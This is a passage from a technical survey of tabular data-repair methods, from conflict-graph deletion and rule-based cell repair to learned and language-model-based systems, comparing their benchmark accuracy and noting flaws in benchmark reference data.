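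The paper gives a bound for MICO when the solver finishes, but the proof has a gap. The bound limits the total penalty of the rows that remain, whereas MICO minimises a cost for the rows it deletes. In the office table, if all rows resembled the conflict-free rows equally, MICO would delete row 1 because it has the most conflicts. Rows 2 and 3 would remain, and their total penalty would be higher than if only row 1 remained, which contradicts the bound.

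Splitting the graph also didn't help in five of the nine tables the paper tested, because all the conflicts in each table formed a single connected part. The tables had 1,000 to 32,561 rows, and the paper used 21 to 2,926 automatically discovered rules per table.

On a table of football players, about 97% of the rows MICO deleted contained errors, compared with about 65% for the earlier method that keeps similar rows. But on a census table called Adult, MICO deleted 7,447 rows, and only about a quarter of them contained errors. PPIS deleted 711 rows from the same table, and 95.4% of them contained errors. The paper attributes MICO's result to the need to resolve every conflict, but PPIS has to do that too. The solver may instead have run out of time, in which case MICO accepts the best answer found so far.

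### What a bound on cost can tell you

A lower bound on how much a repair must delete is sometimes enough to answer a question. In the election example, Brown has 302 votes in a second county. The rival candidate, Green, has either 453 or 630 votes in the first county and 101 in the second. Bar-Yehuda and Even's algorithm subtracts 453 for the conflict between Green's two counts, so any repair must delete at least 453 of the 1,184 votes listed for Green. That leaves Green with at most 731 votes, while Brown has at least 541 + 302 = 843. We can therefore conclude that Brown won without working out which counts are wrong, as long as one of the listed counts for each county is right.

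For training data, it usually matters which rows are wrong, and a small difference in the number of deleted rows can mean a huge difference in probability. Suppose errors are independent and every row has a 90% chance of being correct, so that the smallest repair is also the most probable one. If the smallest repair deletes 10 rows, a repair that deletes 20 is within a ratio of 2, but each extra deletion makes it nine times less probable, so it is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times less probable overall.

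A repair that makes the fewest changes may still keep the wrong values. Miao, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Efficient Algorithms for Data Inconsistency Evaluating and Repairing*, measure how inconsistent a table is by the share of rows that the smallest repair deletes. They estimate this share from a sample, to within a factor of 2 plus a small error. In their example, six orders have the same ZIP code but four different versions of the city and state. Two orders have the correct "Orland Park", and two have "Orlad Park". The smallest repair deletes four of the six orders, but it can keep either pair. If one more order had "Orlad Park", the smallest repair would keep the misspelling and delete the two correct orders, because they would be outnumbered.

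These guarantees don't cover errors that break no rule. In a table of films from the January 2026 tests, 708 rows contained errors, but only 85 rows conflicted with another row. MICO deleted 42 rows, 41 of which contained errors, but its recall was only 0.058. Even an algorithm that always found the smallest repair would have left at least 623 bad rows in the table.

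## How do heuristic and learned systems choose a new value, and how often are they right?

Most practical repair systems do without the guaranteed limits on repair cost discussed so far and try to guess the true value of each wrong cell. Some make matching cells agree, some estimate the probability of each possible value, and some learn from a few corrections made by a person.

Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues (2017), in *HoloClean*, give an example from Chicago's food inspection records, which contain errors from the transcription of inspectors' forms. Four rows describe one restaurant:

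| Row | Business name | Address | City | ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John Veliotis Sr. | 3465 S Morgan St | Chicago | 60608 |
| 2 | John Veliotis Sr. | 3465 S Morgan St | Chicago | 60609 |
| 3 | John Veliotis Sr. | 3465 S Morgan St | Chicago | 60609 |
| 4 | Johnnyo's | 3465 S Morgan St | Cicago | 60608 |

The state is Illinois in every row. A directory of Chicago addresses lists this address under 60608, so the ZIP codes in rows 2 and 3 are wrong. The data must follow three rules: rows with the same business name must have the same ZIP code, rows with the same ZIP code must have the same city and state, and rows with the same city, state and address must have the same ZIP code. The wrong ZIP code in row 2 is a good test because the designs treat it differently.

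### Making matching cells agree

Holistic, a 2013 system, looks for cells that are involved in many violations. *Holistic Data Cleaning* (Chu, Ilyas and Papotti) represents the violations as a conflict hypergraph. Unlike the conflict graphs used for deleting rows, the hypergraph has a node for each cell, and one edge can join all the cells that together break a rule.

For the restaurant, Holistic would proceed as follows:

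1. It finds five violations. Row 1 breaks both the name rule and the address rule with row 2, and does the same with row 3. It also breaks the ZIP code rule with row 4, because "Chicago" and "Cicago" differ.
2. It uses a fast approximate method to look for a small set of cells that touches every violation. The ZIP code in row 1 is part of all five, so Holistic picks that cell.
3. It collects the conditions that a new value must meet. The ZIP code in row 1 must equal those in rows 2 and 3 and differ from the one in row 4.
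4. It takes the most frequent value among the cells that must agree, which is 60609.

Holistic therefore overwrites the correct ZIP code in row 1 and leaves the wrong one in row 2. This single change makes the table satisfy all three rules but adds an error.

For numbers, Holistic looks for the smallest change that meets the conditions. Suppose an employee has 2 days off, one rule requires at least 3 and another at least 4. Holistic finds the new value x that minimises (x − 2)² subject to both limits, which is 4.

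Sometimes the conditions only rule out values. In an example from Chu and colleagues, an employee's city is wrongly listed as New York. This violates one rule about cities and states and another about salaries, and the city is the only cell whose change would resolve both conflicts. Holistic finds the right cell but can only infer that the city isn't New York. It tries again in case another repair supplies a value, and eventually writes a placeholder.

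*BigDansing* (Khayyat, Ilyas and colleagues) does something simpler on much larger tables. It spreads the work over many machines and can run several repair algorithms. The main one groups all cells that must be equal into an equivalence class and gives them the group's most common value. For instance, if three people share the ZIP code 90210 and their cities are LA, SF and LA, all three get LA. This is easy to run in parallel because each machine only has to count values.

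In the restaurant table, the ZIP codes in rows 1, 2 and 3 form a group in which 60609 appears twice and 60608 once. BigDansing makes the same mistake as Holistic. The cities in rows 1 and 4 form another group, in which "Chicago" and "Cicago" each appear once, so counting can't determine which is misspelled.

Voting works well if errors are scattered at random and most copies of a value are correct. Khayyat and colleagues tested it on hospital infection data with 10% random errors added. Precision was 0.71 and recall 0.78 with one rule, and both were above 0.92 with three rules, although the system then needed three rounds because some repairs caused new violations. In the restaurant table, voting chooses the wrong ZIP code because the two wrong entries are identical and outnumber the correct one.

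### Estimating the probability of each value

HoloClean combines the rules with other evidence. It begins with any detector the user chooses, which divides the cells into suspect and trusted ones. For each suspect cell, HoloClean then draws up a list of candidates from the values in the same column. A value v qualifies if it often appears together with some other value u in the suspect cell's row:

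$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{\text{rows containing both } v \text{ and } u}{\text{rows containing } u} \ge \tau$$

Suppose the table had only the four restaurant rows. Of the four rows with this address, two have 60608 and two have 60609, so each ZIP code scores 0.5. Of the three rows with the name John Veliotis Sr., one has 60608 and two have 60609, so they score 0.33 and 0.67. If the threshold τ is 0.5, both ZIP codes are candidates for row 2. If τ is 0.6, only 60609 qualifies, and HoloClean can no longer correct the cell, whatever its other evidence. On the full food inspection table, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered recall from 0.77 to 0.36 but increased precision and made the program faster.

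HoloClean next collects evidence for and against each candidate. It looks at the other values in the row, since some ZIP codes usually go with certain names or cities. It also checks whether the candidate would break a rule and whether it matches an outside directory, if there is one. Finally, it gives some weight to the value already in the cell, because most cells are correct, so the principle of making few changes becomes one piece of evidence among several.

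Each signal k has a weight θ. In slightly simplified form, the probability of candidate v is

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(v)\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(u)\right)}$$

where f is 1 if the signal supports the candidate and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum in the denominator runs over all candidates u. HoloClean learns most of the weights from the trusted cells. It treats their values as correct and looks for the weights that best predict them. If business names predict ZIP codes well in the trusted rows, they get a large weight.

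Take some invented weights for row 2. Being the existing value counts 0.5 for 60609, and appearing more often with this business name counts another 0.7. A match in the address directory counts 2.0 for 60608. The probability of 60608 is then

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{1.2}} \approx 0.69$$

so HoloClean makes the right correction. Without the directory, the probability of 60608 would be only 0.23, and the wrong ZIP code would stay.

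If the model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 repairs with a probability of 0.6 are right, so a reviewer can also use the probability to check the least certain repairs first.

HoloClean can leave some rules broken because enforcing them all exactly is too slow. The faster version that the researchers tested compares each candidate value with the original values of the other cells, so two changes that each look fine may conflict.

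Rekatsinas and colleagues compared this version with Holistic on four tables, without giving HoloClean an outside directory:

| Table | Rows | HoloClean precision | HoloClean recall | HoloClean F1 | Holistic F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.713 | 0.832 | 0.435 |
| Flights | 2,377 | 0.887 | 0.669 | 0.763 | 0 |
| Food inspections | 339,908 | 0.769 | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.235 |
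| Physicians | 2,071,849 | 0.927 | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.512 |

The Flights table combines departure and arrival times from several websites, and most of its cells are suspect. HoloClean did fairly well on it because it could learn which websites were reliable. The two largest tables had no full set of correct values, so the researchers labelled 2,000 and 2,500 cells by hand. All of these cells came from rows that at least one system had flagged, so the recall figures may be biased.

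Rekatsinas and colleagues also tested KATARA, which relies on outside reference data. On the food inspections, every repair it made was right, but it fixed only 31% of the errors because the reference data didn't cover the rest.

### Learning from twenty corrected rows

Baran corrects the cells that a detector, normally Raha, has flagged. It needs no rules, but a person has to correct a few rows. *Semi-Supervised Data Cleaning with Raha and Baran* (Mahdavi and Abedjan, 2021) reports that 20 rows are enough in practice, and that the two programs can use the same 20.

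Baran gets its candidates from three kinds of simple model:

- **The value itself.** These models learn to rewrite a value from its characters. They can learn an exact replacement, such as "Holland" to "Netherlands", or a pattern, such as changing the slashes in 16/11/1990 to full stops.
- **The rest of the row.** These models look at which unflagged values in the column go with the other values in the row.
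- **The rest of the column.** These models propose the column's most common unflagged values.

Each model assigns a confidence score to each candidate, so every pair of an error and a candidate has a list of scores. For each column, Baran trains a classifier on the corrected rows to predict from these scores whether the candidate is right. The classifier for a date column may learn to rely on the models that rewrite patterns, and the one for a ZIP code column may learn to rely on the models that use the address.

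If the detector correctly flags the ZIP codes in rows 2 and 3, the only unflagged ZIP codes for this address are those in rows 1 and 4. Both are 60608, so the address model proposes 60608 with full confidence. The column model might give a higher score to the ZIP code of a district with more restaurants. If the address model predicts the correct values better in the 20 corrected rows, Baran writes 60608 in row 2.

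The result depends on which cells the detector flags. If it had flagged only the ZIP code in row 1, two of the three remaining ZIP codes for the address would have been 60609, and Baran would probably have changed the correct ZIP code in row 1 to 60609. If it had flagged nothing, Baran would have left row 2 unchanged.

Baran can also propose values that appear nowhere in the table. Mahdavi and Abedjan pretrained some of its models on millions of edits from Wikipedia's revision history, from which Baran can learn corrections such as "US" to "United States". HoloClean normally chooses among values already in the column, unless the user supplies a dictionary.

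### A test of twelve algorithms

The 2024 journal version of the study by Ni and colleagues compares 12 repair algorithms, including these four. None uses a large language model, so the study is a good record of how well automatic repair worked before such models became an option. Ni and colleagues report that, across the field at that time, detection had an average F1 above 0.85 on real datasets, while repair remained below 0.7 even when it started from advanced detection results.

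They measured repair on five tables for which correct versions exist:

| Table | Rows | Columns | Stated share of wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 20 | 3% |
| Flights | 2,376 | 7 | 30% |
| Beers | 2,410 | 11 | 16% |
| Rayyan (articles) | 1,000 | 11 | 9% |
| Tax | 200,000 | 15 | 4% |

Only one algorithm, MLNClean, finished the full tax table within 24 hours, so the comparison uses 10,000 of its rows. The researchers used another seven datasets to test how repair affects later analysis. They used programs to search for rules, then checked those rules by hand. They also had to rewrite seven of the algorithms, including Holistic and BigDansing, because the original code wasn't available, so some poor results could be due to differences between the rewritten and original versions.

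Ni and colleagues' example of 100 processed cells showed that a repair can add errors and still have high precision, but precision can also be too harsh. In their notation, a processed cell can go from wrong to right (w2r), wrong to another wrong value (w2w), right to wrong (r2w), or right to right (r2r). The precision they criticise is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r2r + w2r}{r2r + w2r + r2w + w2w}$$

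Replacing one wrong value with another lowers a system's F1, although the number of errors stays the same. For example, Baran had an F1 of only 0.06 on the tax data, mostly because it gave 173 wrong cells another wrong value. But it also fixed 27 errors and broke only two correct cells, so the table improved slightly.

The error drop rate ignores both r2r and w2w. In the same notation, it is

$$\text{error drop rate} = \frac{w2r - r2w}{\text{wrong cells at the start}}$$

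By this measure, most of the algorithms made most of the tables worse. The main results contain only 53 scores because one algorithm, Relative, never finished and two others produced no result for the tax data. Of the 53 scores, 36 are negative, 12 are positive and five are zero. Baran is the only algorithm with a positive score on all five tables. Daisy changed nothing in four of the tables, including Rayyan, where it still came second because all the others except Baran added errors. The worst scores were on the tax data, where Nadeef and Horizon both scored below −50.

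Baran had the advantage of receiving 20 hand-corrected rows and Raha's list of suspect cells, while most of the other systems had to rely on rules and their own error detection.

### How BigDansing fixed 417 errors and added 462

Ni and colleagues also list the individual outcomes for three algorithms. The hospital table began with 509 wrong cells:

| Algorithm | Errors fixed | Errors given another wrong value | Correct cells broken | Errors at the end | F1 |
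|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigDansing | 417 | 2 | 462 | 554 | 0.62 |
| Baran | 221 | 48 | 3 | 291 | 0.63 |
| HoloClean | 248 | 187 | 0 | 261 | 0.65 |

BigDansing fixed 82% of the errors, far more than the other two. But the table has about 19,500 correct cells, and breaking just 2.4% of them was enough to undo all this work. Its error drop rate is

$$\frac{417 - 462}{509} \approx -0.09$$

while Baran's is (221 − 3)/509, or about 0.43. F1 hardly distinguishes the two, although one left the table with 45 more errors than before and the other removed 218.

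The main results differ somewhat from these counts. For BigDansing, the difference is tiny (−0.090 instead of −0.088). For Baran, the main results give 0.487 instead of 0.428, which is exactly HoloClean's score. The gaps are much larger for HoloClean on other tables:

| Table | HoloClean, errors fixed | HoloClean, correct cells broken | Rate from these counts | Rate in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
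| Flights | 1,712 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Beers | 121 | 744 | −0.19 | −3.73 |
| Rayyan | 1,217 | 1,920 | −0.24 | −1.89 |

Ni and colleagues use Flights as an example of HoloClean adding more errors than it removes despite a good F1, but by their own counts it removed about a third of the errors and made only one correct cell wrong. The main results are averages of three runs, which could explain small differences but are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Even if HoloClean's score on Flights were positive, 35 of the 53 scores would still be negative, so the overall finding would hold.

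HoloClean also scored lower here than in its developers' tests, with an F1 of 0.65 on the hospital table instead of 0.83. The two studies used different rules and calculated precision differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Letting a detector veto changes

Most of the damage came from changes to correct cells, so Ni and colleagues ran Raha on each table and let the repair algorithm change only the cells that Raha flagged as errors.

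A veto like this can help a lot even if the detector is imperfect. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the cells in the hospital data that BigDansing fixed and 10% of those it broke. The veto would leave about 334 fixes and 46 new errors, raising the error drop rate from −0.09 to about 0.57. These percentages are invented, but they show why a repair program that changes too much benefits most from a veto.

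In tests of ten algorithms on four tables, the veto prevented damage to correct cells more often than it blocked correct fixes in 35 of the 40 combinations. The clearest exception was Baran on the hospital table, where the veto blocked correct fixes more than twice as often as it prevented damage. Baran already relies on a detector, so it has less to gain from another check.

Raha took one and a half to five minutes per table. The veto may leave rule violations in the data, because the algorithm can't always change the cells it needs to.

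### Typos and plausible wrong values

Ni and colleagues also added errors to four of the tables, making between 10% and 90% of the data wrong. They call an error syntactic if the value doesn't belong in the column, such as a missing value or the typo "Cicago", and semantic if a valid value is in the wrong place, such as 60609 in row 2.

Baran was the best at fixing syntactic errors in every test. It corrected more than half of them in the hospital table even at an error rate of 90%. A typo usually leaves most of the correct value's characters intact, and Baran's models can learn to recover the value from them.

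All the algorithms had trouble with semantic errors, because the only evidence that an otherwise valid value is wrong is in other cells, which may also be wrong. MLNClean did best on these errors, especially in the hospital and beer tables, while Baran did poorly. MLNClean learns how reliable each rule is for particular values, such as one ZIP code and one city, rather than giving the rule the same weight everywhere.

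Ni and colleagues recommend Baran when most errors are syntactic and MLNClean when most are semantic. But Baran could not process 20,000 rows of tax data within a day. For large tables they suggest Horizon, which took about seven and a half hours to process 50,000 rows, although it did badly on the accuracy test with the tax data. They also say that existing algorithms have difficulty producing candidate values that aren't in the available data, and suggest that language models could supply them.

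### Is repair still worth doing?

A table with more errors could still produce a better model if the repairs fix the cells that matter. Ni and colleagues tested this on classification, regression (predicting a number), clustering, and searching for the most similar record.

On the tables with real errors, at least one repair algorithm usually improved the results over those from the dirty data. Regression results hardly changed, probably because the tables contain few numbers. Fully correct data was not always best. For example, one type of classifier did worse on the clean version of Rayyan than on the dirty one.

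The other seven datasets had no verified clean version, so the researchers treated the originals as correct and added errors to both features and labels. Repair helped in almost every condition, apart from a few negligible losses at a 10% error rate. Baran improved results on nearly all of these datasets. However, four-fifths of the added errors were syntactic, the kind that repair programs handle best. In a separate classification test with only semantic errors, the repaired data was barely better than the dirty data, except when MLNClean made the repairs.

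The error drop rate predicts these effects only moderately well. Its average correlation with an algorithm's rank on the later task was 0.53 for classification but between 0.12 and 0.19 for the other three tasks. It still predicted rank better than F1 did on every task except regression.

Ni and colleagues conclude that repairing data for later tasks is always worthwhile, whatever the error rate, as long as one chooses the algorithm carefully. That condition is important because they compared ten algorithms on each task, and the best of ten will often give better results than the dirty data even if a typical one doesn't. Someone without a correct copy of the table can't calculate the error drop rate, but can train a model on each repaired version and on the original, and compare them on trustworthy validation data. The results support doing this much more than they support running any single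 repair program by default.

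## Do language models close the gap between detection and repair?

Language models can propose correct values that appear nowhere in a table, because they have learned many facts from other text. A model may be able to supply the city for a ZIP code, for example, or recognise that "eng" and "English" mean the same language. Most older repair programs couldn't do this.

Telling a model where the errors are doesn't help it much. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, gave three models 154 questions about tables with errors. In one version of each table, reviewers had marked every error that could affect the answer, and the prompt told the model to correct the marked values or leave out those rows. In another, the reviewers had already repaired the errors. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1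 percentage points higher with the repaired tables than with the marked ones. Marking the errors changed accuracy only slightly compared with the original tables, and chance could explain the difference.

### Editing cells and deriving rules

The simplest way to use a language model is to send it rows and ask for corrections. IterClean, for instance, has a model detect errors, check its own findings and repair the values in a loop. This gets expensive because every row requires more calls to the model. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also warns that such loops can introduce new errors.

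The gains from direct editing vary between datasets. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares Jellyfish-7B, a language model adapted for preparing data, with Baran. Jellyfish-7B's repair F1 on the hospital table was 0.89, and Baran's was 0.58. But the two were almost level on the beers table (0.78 and 0.76) and on Flights (0.63 and 0.64).

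A language model can also derive rules for ordinary code to apply. *LLMClean* (Biester, Abdelaal and Del Gaudio, 2024) uses a language model to identify related columns and produces rules such as ZIP code → city. It then flags any city that differs from the most common one for its ZIP code, and a separate program, such as Baran, replaces it. On the hospital table, LLMClean with Baran had a repair F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an earlier detector with Baran. Replacing Baran with a machine-learning method for filling in values raised LLMClean's score to 0.79.

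Because LLMClean relies on voting, it can flag a correct value that is outnumbered by wrong ones, as in the Chicago restaurant example.

Cocoon also writes the replacements. In *Data Cleaning Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and Wu (2024) describe how it maps "English" to "eng" and "French" to "fre", then applies the mapping to the whole column with a database query. They reported an F1 of 0.90 on the hospital table and 0.87 on the film table, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 for Raha with Baran. But when another team ran Cocoon in 2026, it scored 0.59 and 0.00. The two tests used different language models, and Cocoon's developers were more lenient about differences in format, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking these systems.

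Cocoon did worst on the Flights table, which lists one flight's actual arrival time as 10:30 p.m. in five rows, 10:31 in four, 10:28 in three and 10:39 in one. Zhang, Huang and Wu argue that keeping the conflicting times is better than picking one.

Some systems use a language model only to improve detection. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026), a model writes new rules whenever a bad row gets past the existing checks and causes a failure. Filters then discard rules that don't run, are incorrect, duplicate others or don't generalise. In an example based on the team's work with the Austrian Post, a rule could catch addresses with "Unknown" as the street but couldn't supply the correct street.

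### Writing a reusable program

TabClean uses language models to write a repair program, which then runs without them. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TABCLEAN*, describe the process:

1. A person corrects a sample of rows, which takes one to two hours.
2. Language models diagnose the errors in the sample, plan repairs and write a Python program.
3. TabClean runs the program on the sample, compares the result with the person's corrections, and sends the mistakes back to the models for another attempt.
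4. It keeps the best version and runs it on the full table. The same program can also clean later tables with the same columns.

Every repair in the program has a guard, a condition that a cell must meet before the program may change it. In a table of tax records, the program removes the decimal part of a number only if all the digits after the decimal point are zeros, so it changes "7.0" to "7" but leaves "1.9519792" alone. TabClean also skips errors that can't be corrected without outside evidence.

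Wang and colleagues compared TabClean with four other systems on rows outside the labelled sample. The table shows repair F1:

| Table | HoloClean | Baran | Cocoon | IterClean | TabClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Flights | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Beers | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Tax | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Rayyan | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
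| Movies | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

TabClean was also fast and cheap. It took under five minutes and eight cents' worth of model calls for the 200,000 rows of tax data. Baran took almost 90 hours, and IterClean's model calls cost about $93.

Part of this lead comes from TabClean having more labels, with between 110 and 369 corrected rows per table compared with Baran's 20. TabClean's F1 on the hospital table fell to 0.13 when it had only ten corrected rows. The scoring was also lenient for every system, because replacing one wrong value with another counted only as a missed error and didn't reduce precision.

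The tax program strips leading zeros from ZIP codes, so 00627 becomes 627. This matches the benchmark's reference values, but US ZIP codes have five digits, so the same repair would damage a real address list.

More elaborate systems aren't necessarily better. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) tested agents that could gather evidence from inside and outside the table. The agents were meant to leave ambiguous cases alone or pass them to a person. The version with the most capabilities was not consistently better at either detection or repair.

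### Pairing a large model with a small one

Chen, Wang and Zhang's system, LasRepair++, uses a large model only once per table. GPT-5 receives the column names and a few rows, and estimates how useful each column is for predicting each of the others. A much smaller model, T5-large, then learns to predict the unflagged cells from the columns that GPT-5 rated as useful. It fills in the flagged cells and trains again on the repaired table, with less weight on rows whose repairs are uncertain. The process repeats up to ten times.

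Across seven tables, LasRepair++ had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best other system on each table. Its average error drop rate was 0.77, compared with 0.61. However, Chen, Wang and Zhang assume a perfect detector, so LasRepair++ changes only cells known to be wrong. It can't break a correct cell, and its error drop rate can't be negative. BigDansing had negative rates on every table it finished, so it must have changed correct cells. The test doesn't show how much damage LasRepair++ would do with a detector that sometimes flags correct cells.

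Most of the gain came from training the small model repeatedly on the table itself, and the large model, GPT-5, contributed little. Training the small model only once reduced the average F1 from 0.81 to 0.67, while removing GPT-5's choice of columns reduced it by less than 2%.

### Real names and invented names

Public benchmarks describe real hospitals, films and breweries, which a language model may have read about. A high benchmark score may not carry over to data the model hasn't read about, such as a company's private customer list. Yang and colleagues designed a test called CoRe to measure how heavily repair depends on familiar names.

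The experiment started with 1,000 rows each from the hospital, film and beer tables and added three other versions. One contains fresh real records with the same kinds of errors. The other two keep the original rows and error positions but replace names, addresses and other identifying details. One of these uses invented names made of English words, and the other uses names made of meaningless syllables.

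| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Original and word names | Whether the names are familiar, and whether real-world links between fields still hold |
| Word names and syllable names | Whether the names consist of English words |
| Fresh records and word names | Real or invented names, but also the difficulty of the records |
| Original and fresh records | Possible exposure to the benchmark, but also the difficulty of the records |

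Yang and colleagues tested four commercial models and four smaller open ones. In each prompt, they gave the model 20 rows about different entities and asked for corrections, without showing any examples. A model got credit for detection if it changed a wrong cell, and for repair if the new value was also right.

Nearly all the errors in the hospital table replace a character with x. "Birminghxm" is easy to repair for a model that has learned the name of the city. In an invented name such as "Drikxl", the x still looks suspicious, but the missing letter could be almost anything. The commercial models' F1 scores on the identifying columns reflect this:

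| Model | Repair, original | Repair, fresh | Repair, word names | Repair, syllable names | Detection, syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly repaired 28 of the 219 errors in the syllable version. Its scores imply that it changed about 130 cells and that almost all of them contained errors, so most of its edits replaced one wrong value with another.

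GPT-6.1-Sol lost much less. It changed 105 cells in the syllable version and got 100 of them right. All the invented names use the same 24 syllables, and in 95 of the damaged names only one repair fits that set. GPT-6.1-Sol correctly repaired 74 of those 95, while the other commercial models repaired 8 to 12. So a model can repair unfamiliar names if the data contains a strong enough pattern, but the pattern here is a by-product of how the researchers made the names. GPT-6.1-Sol repaired only 6 of 97 damaged digits, which have no such pattern.

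The models probably did well on the original table because they had learned about the hospitals, not because they had memorised the benchmark. All four commercial models scored higher on the fresh records, most of which describe the same hospitals with newer data. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several open models ten consecutive rows of a benchmark and asked for the next one. The researchers found no evidence of memorised rows after excluding values that could be predicted from other rows.

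### Choosing a year for an invented film

The film results are stranger, because the models did worse even where renaming removed no evidence. The same 190 ranges of years appear in the original and renamed tables, and the middle year is correct for 88% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of the ranges correctly for real films, but only 18% with word names and 13% with syllable names, where it mostly chose the first year. The other three commercial models also did much worse on the invented films.

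A program that always chose the middle year would have beaten all the models on the invented films, but nothing in the prompt indicated which year to prefer. For real films, the models may have relied on facts they had learned, or a familiar title may have changed how they read the range. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Repairing formatting errors, such as the states attached to city names in the beer table, depends less on whether the names are familiar. Seven of the eight models did about as well with syllable names as with real ones, while Qwen3.8-Max fell from 122 repairs to 82. The number of repairs varied widely between models. GPT-6.1-Sol repaired all 127 of these city names in both versions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 20 in the original and 22 in the syllable version.

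### Better prompts and whole tables

DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved a lot when Yang and colleagues gave it 20 corrected rows and the exact positions of the errors. Its F1 on the identifying columns of the beer table rose from 0.27 to 1.00, so its earlier poor score there came from missing instructions. On the hospital table with syllable names, F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.75, though some of that gain may have come from corrected rows that happened to contain the missing value. On the film table with word names, F1 rose only from 0.04 to 0.09, because the examples couldn't supply the invented films' codes or missing credits.

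Invented names made little difference to programs that could use repeated records in the table. With the whole hospital table and perfect detection, Baran scored at least 0.91 on all four versions and TabClean at least 0.96. On the film table, where each film appears only once, Baran scored about 0.26 and TabClean almost zero, even with real names.

Wang and colleagues suggested that TabClean scored lower on the hospital table because identifiers and addresses needed outside evidence. In the CoRe results, TabClean repaired these columns almost perfectly using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which makes that explanation less likely.

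The CoRe study doesn't cover Claude or Gemini, and it ran the four commercial models with reasoning switched off or set to low effort. A newer model, or one allowed more reasoning, might detect more patterns like the 24 syllables. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of size in only one family, Qwen2.5. Between the 7 and 32 billion parameter models, the hospital score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with real names but stayed below 0.05 with syllable names.

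### When the table contradicts a familiar fact

Knowledge from outside the table can also lead a model to change values it should leave alone. Yang and colleagues tested this by putting real film titles into the table with invented director credits. For example, the row for *Taken* lists Stanley Kubrick instead of the real director, Pierre Morel. The task was to keep the listed name. The researchers counted only films whose real director the model could name when asked separately.

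| Model | Changed to the real director, standard prompt | Changed to the real director, prompt to follow the table |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 of 55 | 35 of 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

The commercial models changed 68% to 100% of the directors under the standard prompt. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the prompt didn't specify whether the table or the real world should take priority, and anyone cleaning an ordinary film database would want Morel. The second prompt told the models to favour evidence in the table. GPT-6.1-Sol then made no such changes, but the other commercial models still changed 17.5% to 40.4% of the directors.

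When the same rows had invented titles, no model changed a director to the real one, so the familiar title triggered the rewriting. Models changed cities much less often. Under the standard prompt, the highest rate was about 4% for hospitals and 14% for breweries.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

These repair scores assume that the benchmark's reference values are right. In Rayyan, a table of biomedical articles that many repair studies use, a large share of the reference values are wrong. The reference differs from the "dirty" table in 948 cells, and 722 of these are dates that seem to have gone through a faulty spreadsheet conversion. For example, 1/1/13 in the dirty table becomes 1/13/01 in the reference, which changes the year from 2013 to 2001.

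Yang and colleagues compared a sample of these cells with PubMed, a database of medical literature, and could match only about 55% of the sample to an article. Of the 44 dates they matched, the dirty table had the right publication year for 42, and the reference had the wrong year for 43.

A program can therefore get a high score on Rayyan by damaging correct dates. Yang and colleagues found that 434 of the 461 credited repairs in TabClean's published output reproduced the faulty date conversion. TabClean had learned it from corrected examples that contained the same fault, so its F1 of 0.92 on this table is not good evidence that it makes data more accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored a journal's serial number to 0003-3022, which matches PubMed, but got no credit because the reference has "22-Mar".

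The faulty reference may also help explain why one type of classifier in Ni and colleagues' tests did worse on the "clean" version of Rayyan than on the dirty one.

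## Can one repair only what the model needs?

The repair methods discussed so far are meant to make the data correct. If the data is used only to train a model, an error matters only if it changes the model, and many errors don't. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to repair only the errors that matter. Influence and Shapley scores also measure how examples affect a model, but they don't account for what the true value of a missing or wrong cell might be.

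### Gaps that cannot change the model

A hard-margin classifier on a number line puts its boundary halfway between the closest negative and positive examples. With a negative example at 0 and a positive one at 2, the boundary is at 1.

If we now add a positive example whose position is missing but must be between 6 and 10, the example at 2 is still the closest positive one, so the boundary stays at 1 and we don't need to look up the missing value. If the position could be anywhere between 0.5 and 10, we would need to look it up, because a new example at 0.5 would move the boundary to 0.25.

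Zhen, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning*, call a model certain if it is optimal however the gaps are filled:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w L(X^r, w) \quad \text{for every } X^r \in X^R$$

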